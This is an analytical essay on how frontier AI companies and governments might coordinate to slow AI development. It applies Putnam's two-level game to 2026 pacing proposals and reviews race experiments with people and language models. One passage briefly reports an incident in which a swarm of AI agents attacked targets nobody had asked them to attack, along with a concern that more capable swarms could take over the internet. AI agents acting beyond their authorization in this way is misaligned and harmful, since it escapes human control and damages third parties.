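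## Two-level models and the 2026 proposals to slow down

Even companies that trust each other may be unable to pause together, because each leader also has to satisfy the people they answer to. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, studied the same problem among governments and called it a two-level game, a negotiation in which each negotiator must also win approval at home.

### How a two-level game works

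Putnam began with a summit in Bonn in 1978. West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. All three promises had powerful opponents at home, yet the governments carried out nearly all of the package. Putnam argued that this was possible because each government also contained a minority that already wanted the policy. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favored the stimulus but might never have got it past his coalition partners and the banks without foreign pressure, which let him say at home that the other countries had insisted.

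In the model, each leader negotiates at two tables, one with foreign leaders and one at home with legislators, interest groups and advisers. The leaders first reach a tentative agreement with each other, then each takes it home for ratification. Putnam used "ratification" for any decision at home that an agreement needs, whether or not there is a formal vote. For example, ratification fails if a government promises its creditors to cut spending and the labor unions refuse to cooperate.

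People at home can accept or reject the agreement, but they can't change it without reopening the talks. They therefore compare it with having no agreement, which may be much worse than the agreement they would have written. A negotiator's win-set is all the agreements that their home group would approve, and a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements that were rejected in one capital or the other, and Putnam thought war became almost inevitable once it was clear that the win-sets didn't overlap.

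People who lose little when talks fail will approve fewer deals, so their win-set is smaller. Stricter approval rules also shrink the win-set. The US Senate, for example, must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, which rules out some deals that a simple majority would pass.

A small win-set can help a negotiator. During the talks over the Panama Canal, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty had to be acceptable to 67 senators. This gave Panama a reason to settle for less. But if both sides' home groups are that demanding, there may be no deal that both would accept, and the talks collapse.

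Negotiators can also agree to something and not do it. Putnam called this voluntary defection when they break a promise because they gain from breaking it, and involuntary defection when they can't get people at home to accept the agreement. In the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. The two kinds of defection can be hard to tell apart, partly because a negotiator who cheats has a reason to blame the people at home.

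### Company leaders and governments at the two tables

No published work appears to apply Putnam's model to AI companies. *AI regulation*, an article on regulatory competition, comes fairly close. It draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires*, which describes governments contending with each other on one level and with technology companies on another. Bradford's levels differ from Putnam's because nobody has to ratify an agreement.

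His model applies to AI in two cases. When the heads of frontier companies discuss a slower pace, their home groups are their directors, investors and staff. Directors may be able to dismiss the leader, investors can refuse to pay for the next training run, and researchers can leave for a rival. When governments discuss a slower pace, their home groups are voters, legislators and industry, including the AI companies that are the negotiators in the first case.

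Suppose company A's backers would accept a joint delay of up to 12 weeks before the next training run, and company B's would accept up to 6. The two leaders can agree on any delay up to 6 weeks. If A's leader wants 12 weeks and B's leader wants as little as possible, B's leader benefits from having impatient backers, because she can truthfully say they wouldn't accept more than 6. But suppose A's backers think a delay of less than 4 weeks isn't worth the disruption. If B's backers lower their limit to 3 weeks, the leaders can't reach a deal.

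Suppose the leaders agree to wait 6 weeks, but B's leader secretly starts training after 4 to get ahead. This is voluntary defection. It would be involuntary if she had promised 10 weeks, expecting to win over her investors, and they made her start after 6. A's leader sees a broken promise in both cases. Penalties could deter voluntary defection, but preventing involuntary defection requires smaller promises or more patient investors.

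In this example, most of the public wants a delay of at least 26 weeks. The public has no part in either company's internal negotiations, so its preference affects the outcome only if it changes the longest delay the backers will accept. A law could do that, but only if it raises the limit for both companies.

| Situation | A's ceiling | B's ceiling | Longest possible deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 12 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
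| A law that affects only A | 30 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| A law that affects both, but B less | 30 weeks | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| A law that raises both far enough | 30 weeks | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |

The backers' ceilings are low largely because they fear that someone outside the deal will overtake them. A law that binds every company removes much of that fear. Lawmakers could also order everyone to wait 26 weeks, which would have the same effect as raising both ceilings because the backers could no longer choose a shorter delay. A third company with a ceiling of 2 weeks would cut the longest voluntary deal to 2 weeks but would not affect a compulsory one.

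The analogy has weaknesses. In Putnam's basic model, the negotiator has no preferences of her own and just wants a deal that people at home will like. AI leaders have strong views about pace, and some control the people who are supposed to approve their decisions. If Musk or Zuckerberg told a rival that his shareholders would never accept 12 weeks, the rival could point out that he outvotes them. Altman and Amodei could say it more convincingly. (Even a founder with voting control may worry that investors will sell or researchers will leave.)

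A pause also differs from a treaty, which is approved or rejected at home, because a company's backers may never vote on it. They grow impatient over weeks, so a leader may discover the limit of what they will tolerate only by reaching it. Historians have also disputed how well the model fits diplomacy. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) challenges it with new archival research on the Vietnam War talks.

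### What the companies' staff and leaders asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about automating AI research. They warned that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

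The signers asked only for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown and committed none of their companies to anything. But they included people whose departure would hurt their companies: Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI group, and Amodei with several of his co-founders. A leader would now have trouble convincing people that the research staff would never tolerate a delay. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

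Amodei went further on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that two things had changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

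He dismissed the pause that others had proposed in 2023, because there would have been little to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to show the behavior that researchers needed to study. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
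2. **Coordination among democracies:** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

These steps need approval from different people. Anthropic's own backers can approve the first. The second needs the consent of every major company's backers and help from the government, and the third needs two or more governments to each win the support of their domestic groups. Amodei listed the steps in this order but said they needn't happen strictly in sequence. The first would make the other two easier, since a company that can learn what its rival is doing through an evaluator has less to fear from voluntary defection.

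The other leaders replied within a day or so. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also let in evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Hassabis also expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) described as three words that required him to give up nothing. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, backed the independent auditors but wanted open models to be able to thrive at the frontier and no handful of companies to control it.

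Altman's reply is stronger evidence than Musk's because it included a commitment that outsiders could check. Mowshowitz found that by the end of November the companies had fallen slightly short of it. They let evaluators in but didn't give them an employee's full access, since even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. In Putnam's terms this may be involuntary defection, with leaders promising more than their colleagues would hand over, though outsiders can't rule out voluntary defection.

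### Why companies can't simply agree to wait

Governments make treaties openly, but competing companies that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements that reduce competition. A pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models could look like two manufacturers agreeing to limit supply. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that he asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

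*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already described real concern inside frontier companies that working together would attract regulators, and noted that Anthropic had asked for guidance on what the law permits. It also quoted a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Keeping that promise might raise antitrust questions.

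Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Altman, however, said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work on safety standards. He was right about much of what companies might do, since each can publish its own rules, invite evaluators in or delay its own model without asking a rival. But the promise that matters most in the example, "we will wait 6 weeks if you do", carries the greatest legal risk.

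Antitrust law is therefore both a real obstacle for leaders and a convenient excuse. A leader who doesn't want to slow down can say she would if the law allowed it. An exemption would take away that excuse, but it would also let the companies make agreements that benefit them and hurt customers. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by exempting only agreements on safety and pace, and by requiring a government official to attend the companies' discussions.

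### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the leaders' call almost at once. On September 14 he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He had already said that "whoever wins AI, wins" on a visit to Ireland.

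Putnam's model explains why this leaves so little room for a deal. Someone who thinks that the danger is a hoax and that the winner takes everything sees no harm in failing to agree and enormous harm in slowing down, so very few agreements look better to them than none. Refusing also carried little political risk, since voters ranked AI low among their concerns. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, and the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections.

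Chinese commentators weren't receptive either. The state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, as Alberto Romero reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. They had some grounds, because Amodei's essay asks the US to slow down while widening its lead over China through chip controls and tighter security, as a column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, pointed out. Drawing on Roussel and colleagues' model, the columnist argued that a laggard stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it runs short of chips. Amodei's essay gives three paragraphs to chips but one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

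After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

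So the two win-sets overlap somewhere, which wasn't obvious in mid-September. Amodei had set out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. What Trump and Xi discussed belongs near the bottom of that range, because neither side would have to delay training a model. It was also easy to approve at home, because hardly any voter in either country wants machines to start a war by themselves.

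At the international level, governments would have trouble checking each other's compliance. The New Indian Express column draws a comparison with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because nobody could reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Amodei's precedent was SALT, the US-Soviet talks that capped missiles, which satellites can count. But from outside, a data center training the next model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Without a way to detect cheating, each government would have little reason to rely on the other's promise to slow down, even if both leaders meant it.

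*America First*, a newsletter essay, discusses whether the US needs China's agreement at all. If only American companies can build frontier models, the US could slow them down by itself until China got close. Amodei also thinks the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Acting alone would remove the negotiation between governments for a few months and leave only the domestic one, which is where Trump's refusal came from.

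### A speed limit that everyone can measure

Companies can't keep to a limit on AI progress unless they agree on how to measure it. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred "pacing" to "pause". In November OpenAI suggested a measure called perplexity, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. OpenAI published a record of how well its models predicted its own computer code. The evaluator METR used those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that a score closely related to perplexity had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This acceleration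 supports Amodei's first reason for alarm.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible measure. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

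Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.

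Kaplan's last objection is the most damaging to a speed limit. Two companies could both stop pretraining at a perplexity of 8. One might release its model as it is, while the other spends three more months training its model to write software and run long projects. Both would have kept to the limit, but the second would have a much more capable and perhaps more dangerous model. Holmstrom and Milgrom described a similar problem with paying teachers for test scores. A perplexity limit might still help as one of several limits, alongside tests of what the finished model can do.

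Still, within two weeks of OpenAI's first post, two rivals had published comparable figures about their own progress and begun arguing about a common measure. They did this without an antitrust exemption, but they hadn't agreed to wait for each other.

### The laws that might bind everyone

Amodei's second essay, also from November 30, asked Congress for the kind of rule that would raise every company's ceiling at once. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He set out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*:

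- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
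- Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

The fourth principle comes closest to the weeks in the example. It amounts to a delay of about 9 to 13 weeks, which is more than company B's backers would have accepted but at most half of what the public wanted. It would slow progress by less than that, because researchers could keep working with their older models during the delay. The fifth could slow AI far more or hardly at all, depending on the levels, which Amodei left to a qualified agency without proposing values.

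Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence permanently, as does Senator Bernie Sanders, answered that blog posts are nice but laws are better. Mowshowitz asked Amodei to state plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, joined it. His answer would help separate his motives from his circumstances, since competition explains much of his speed if he would want the pause, and his view of the benefits explains more of it if he wouldn't.

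*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. But the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so Amodei may have been writing for the next Congress. An election can replace much of the home group in a few weeks.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already introduced a narrower bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require frontier companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside review, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee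 this Summer*). The bill would make companies more careful about particular models, but it has no waiting period like Amodei's.

### What the leaders might really want

Some critics think the leaders want to protect their position. David Sacks, a technology investor and a prominent voice on AI policy, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives in September. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stifle new companies that can't afford to comply and could also hurt open models, which anyone can download and which may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic's business. The magazine also objects that the outside evaluators have ties to Anthropic, which is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

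Trump made nearly the opposite accusation, that the regulation would bankrupt the companies. The two accusations can't both be true, and the cartel theory is more plausible because economists have long known that industries often shape their own regulation. A freeze would also benefit whichever company was ahead, which by September was arguably Anthropic.

But some of the details fit the theory badly. Amodei has asked for regulation since at least 2023, when he testified to a Senate committee and Anthropic had much less of a lead to protect. His proposed law would exempt smaller companies. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they have complied with the law. A company that only wanted a shield from competitors would have little reason to give up a shield from lawsuits. Musk's support is awkward for the theory too,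 because a freeze would leave his company behind. (He might hope to catch up while the others slow down.)

This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Amodei believes much of what he writes. A leader can be sincerely frightened and still prefer the remedy that hurts his own company least.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and he is willing to grant that the concern is genuine. He objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the person proposing it runs the company that is winning and is about to sell shares. His objection doesn't depend on motives. A judge with a stake in a case has to step aside even if she is honest, and Karpf would apply much the same standard to the people who set the pace of AI.

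Amodei partly accepts this in his second essay, since he wants regulators to have the power to block a model. The remaining disagreement is over who writes the rules and who chooses the regulators. In the example with 12 and 6 weeks, Karpf objects that the two leaders are discussing 6 weeks at all while the people who want 26 have no part in the discussion.

### How companies influence the public's representatives

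The public is represented in the legislature, where the companies also have a large presence. OpenAI's lobbyists have backed provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to Washington Examiner reporting cited in amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. This lobbying isn't sinister in itself, because a company that wants common rules ought to support some. The bill's strictest tier would cover only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, which includes OpenAI and excludes start-ups.

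A company's first requests are more revealing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June gave far more detail on preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules, than on how to measure risk, define thresholds or choose assessors. If Congress adopted preemption quickly and left the rest for later, companies would be free of state safety laws before a federal system was working. Anthropic published its own proposal eight days after OpenAI's, for a testing regime modeled on aviation safety, and Amodei promised it "substantial financial backing".

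Preemption has drawn the most opposition. The draft that the FRONTIER Act came from would block, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. According to Roll Call (2026), the advocacy group ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts in June urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it didn't justify overriding the states.

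Both sides also fund election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political committee that favors light national rules over state ones, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards (and is not the British polling firm). The side that wanted less regulation therefore started with about five times as much money, though both sides could raise more before the midterms.

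Executives have influenced the debate as well as the elections. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen had already called a Chinese victory the single greatest risk of AI. Twenty months after the advertisement, Trump gave much the same reason for refusing to slow down.

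Wang and Andreessen didn't write the September essay, so this isn't one group contradicting itself. But parts of the industry had helped persuade Washington that losing the race was the worst outcome, which made the government's win-set smaller. Brockman's position is harder to explain, since he financed a committee that opposed state rules and then co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence. He may want one national or international rule in place of fifty state ones. A test of that would be whether he supports a binding federal limit when Congress has one to vote on.

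## Experiments on racing and on how leaders differ from the public

Race models depend on assumptions about how people behave when a rival is close. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these assumptions in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited players online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a race for technological supremacy.

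### How the race worked

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing what the other would choose. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

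Players also earned a small number of points each round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of a setback. A player who chose it in every round faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race.

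The table applies these rules to a race of nine rounds, the average length. It gives the points that one player could expect.

| Choices over nine rounds | 10% ceiling | 60% ceiling | 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

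Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move turns a tie into a win. Even with a 90% ceiling, it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99. Each player therefore has a strong incentive to get slightly ahead at every ceiling, and knows that the rival has the same incentive. If both play Unsafe in every round, they end up much worse off at the two higher ceilings than if both had always played Safe.

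### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han pre-registered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Their main regressions cover 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onward.

They expected players with a 90% ceiling to choose Safe more often than players with a 60% ceiling. In fact, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's own attitude to risk to matter. Before the race, each player had picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Players who picked the bolder gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe. (One choice among small gambles is a crude measure of temperament, so bold executives might still run bold companies.)

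After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a 10% ceiling, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions, which adjust for players' backgrounds. The groups played at different times between June 2024 and July 2025, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. So it's unclear how much of the extra risk-taking came from the lower ceiling.

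### Copying a rival and falling behind

The results did not support their predictions, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level with the rival, this means a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe becomes about 65% if the rival has just chosen Unsafe.

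The second pattern, which gave the paper its title, is that when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. The coefficient is −0.296 for each step of lead (p = 0.048), so falling one step behind raises a 50% chance of switching to about 57%.

This second result is fragile. If the regression leaves out the player's first move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). The result also holds only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler regression that estimates one effect of position across all situations, being behind makes no significant difference. That regression could still miss a real effect, because players get ahead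 by choosing Unsafe, which tends to put habitual risk-takers in front.

The rules of the game also encourage players who are behind to gamble. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose risks nothing by choosing Unsafe. A leader gambles for resurrection for a similar reason, because defeat already means losing office. An AI company in last place has more to lose, since an accident could still ruin it.

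Exploratory results deserve less weight than pre-registered ones because researchers who search their data after a prediction fails have many patterns to try. When there is no real effect, about 1 test in 20 will still look significant by the usual standard, which a p-value of 0.048 only just meets. The copying result is much less likely to be a fluke, and it matches the findings of many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But it weakens in the type of regression the researchers had originally planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), which would raise a 50% chance to 57%.

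Neither pattern proves that one player's move caused the next. Suppose Ann opens with Unsafe because she always plays aggressively, and Ben answers with Unsafe. When Ann chooses Unsafe again, she seems to be copying Ben, although she would have done it anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this problem and describe their results as associations.

If people do copy their rivals, one company's rushed release could lead others to rush, and visible caution could spread in the same way. But the players in the experiment could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round. An AI executive sees a rival's releases but very little of its safety work, so she may copy only its speed.

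The results also agree with earlier contest experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review. People often take more risk when doing so improves their standing against others, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the prize. The size of the effect varies with the details of the contest and the people in it. None of the cited experiments appears to have studied company managers.

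### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Han and Fernández Domingos joined a larger team that tested language models in the same race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, most of them small and cheap, with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose it less often, while Google's three Gemini models chose it more often (73% to 83%). GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%.

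People and models played differently even when their averages were similar. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, people's games fell into all eleven, while those of GPT-5-nano and the two Claude models mostly fell into two or three. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the patterns. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people would do next, but one of the weakest for GPT-5.4-nano.

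Fernández Domingos and Han's theoretical model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicted human players' choices poorly. With the model's main settings, players choose Unsafe 98% of the time when the ceiling is 60% and 2% of the time when it is 90%. Human players showed no such drop. Claude Opus 5 did, choosing Unsafe almost always when the ceiling was low and almost never when it was high.

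Pham and colleagues found several reasons not to use language models as stand-ins for executives, who rarely have time for experiments. They tested how well a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed with the story used to present the game, even when the rules stayed the same. The larger models may have understood the game better, but this test didn't include them.

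The researchers also told some models what kind of executive they were playing. Changing the description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitude to risk was almost uncorrelated with Unsafe choices (−0.015). A model told to play a bold executive is following an instruction when it takes risks, so its behavior is poor evidence of how a bold person would run an AI company.

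The study is more useful for showing how people differ. In a rough sorting of the human players, 39% started cautiously, and about half started aggressively and then reacted to their rival. Each frontier company has one chief executive, who wasn't chosen at random, so even a perfect estimate of the average player's behavior would be a weak guide to the choices of five such people.

### Whether leaders react differently from the public

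The players in the race experiment were members of the public, with an average age of 28. To apply the results to executives, we have to assume that leaders react to pressure much as other people do. Some evidence on this comes from politics, where researchers have run the same experiments on leaders and the public. For example, they might tell half of each group that a hostile country has nuclear weapons, then measure how much this changes support for a military strike.

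In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer reviewed 26 studies of this kind. The elite participants were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and similar people. He compared how much 162 experimental changes affected the responses of elites and the public. After correcting for the number of comparisons, he found a significant difference between the two groups in only 19, or 12%.

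Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, checked this result. It held up when they removed unsuitable comparisons, although the share of comparisons showing a significant difference between elites and the public rose to 23% when they combined similar ones. But most of the experiments had little effect on either group. Only 28 of the changes had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 had one on the elites. If neither group reacts to a change, the lack of a difference between them isn't informative.

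Among the 28 changes that moved the public, the two groups differed significantly in 43%. Among the 30 that moved elites, they differed in 63%. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because some of the effects must have arisen by chance in one group, so the other group had no reason to show them. But small samples could also have hidden many real differences. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it is looking for. The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Kertzer's 12% suggests: leaders often react as other people do, but nobody has a good estimate of how often.

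Kertzer also compared how 5,741 leaders and 20,479 members of the public answered foreign policy questions between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. Much of the disagreement seems to have come from the kinds of people who become leaders rather than from the experience of leading.

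If the same is true of AI, changing who leads the companies might do more to close the gap with the public than changing executives' pay or their boards. The adjustment doesn't shrink the actual gap between the public and current leaders. Correlations can also hide large disagreements. If leaders' support for every proposal were 20 points higher than the public's, the correlation would be perfect, but leaders would still go ahead with many proposals that most people opposed.

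Leaders and the public also seem to behave alike when they can help their own side. *Elitism versus Populism* (Bram, 2025) reports five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public. The groups were similarly willing to entrench their party's power. This fits the idea that many people who want AI to slow down would speed it up if they ran a frontier company.

Leaders may also not realize that they disagree with the public. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Alexander Furnas said he had found that people overestimate how much the public agrees with them about policy. Correcting such mistakes may not help much. The interviewer described related research in which Adam Thal found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial struggles but barely changed their opinions when they learned the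 truth. AI executives have had years of polls about the pace of AI development, so ignorance of public opinion is unlikely to explain much of what they do.

All of these studies are about politics. Politicians need the public's votes, which gives them a reason to think like the public. AI executives don't have that reason, so they could well resemble the public less than politicians do.

### Role-played races

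Role-playing exercises are closer to the real decisions than online experiments are. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes *Intelligence Rising*, a game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019, in which players sit around a table and act out possible futures for AI with cards and dice. They can talk to one another, whereas the online players could communicate only through their choices.

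Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 of these games, which they and other facilitators ran over four years. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and players had trouble avoiding catastrophe without international cooperation. Companies' interests were also hard to align with their countries' interests.

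The online race couldn't have revealed that last problem, because it included no governments. But it's hard to know how much the game produced these results. The facilitators ran the games and chose which patterns to report, so their expectations could have affected both the play and the reporting. A game about an AI race also encourages people to race. Nobody loses money or a job by playing recklessly, and a cautious game may be less fun.

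The games were not enough to validate fears that competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology, although Axios described them as doing so. The organizers would need to run some games with a rival and others without one, assign players to them at random, and have people who didn't know the study's purpose score the decisions.

Senior people will take part in exercises like these, at least in government. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played cabinet members responding to a crisis involving AI. The officials weren't racing anyone, so the sessions are evidence about how governments handle an emergency, not about why companies hurry.

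### Adding someone who can be harmed

In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, only the player who had taken the risk lost money in a setback, and the players were gambling with winnings of a few pounds. No bystander had a reason to object, so the experiment has no counterpart to the public, and a high rate of Unsafe choices in it isn't evidence that players ignored anyone's wishes.

The experiment also can't establish how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because every player had a rival. Measuring that would require some players to develop the technology alone.

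Adding a third participant would make the experiment much more relevant to AI. She would not race, but she would start with £2 of her own and lose it if the winner had a setback. Before the race, she and the players would each name the highest ceiling at which they would want it to go ahead. The difference between her answer and the players' answers would directly measure the gap in risk thresholds.

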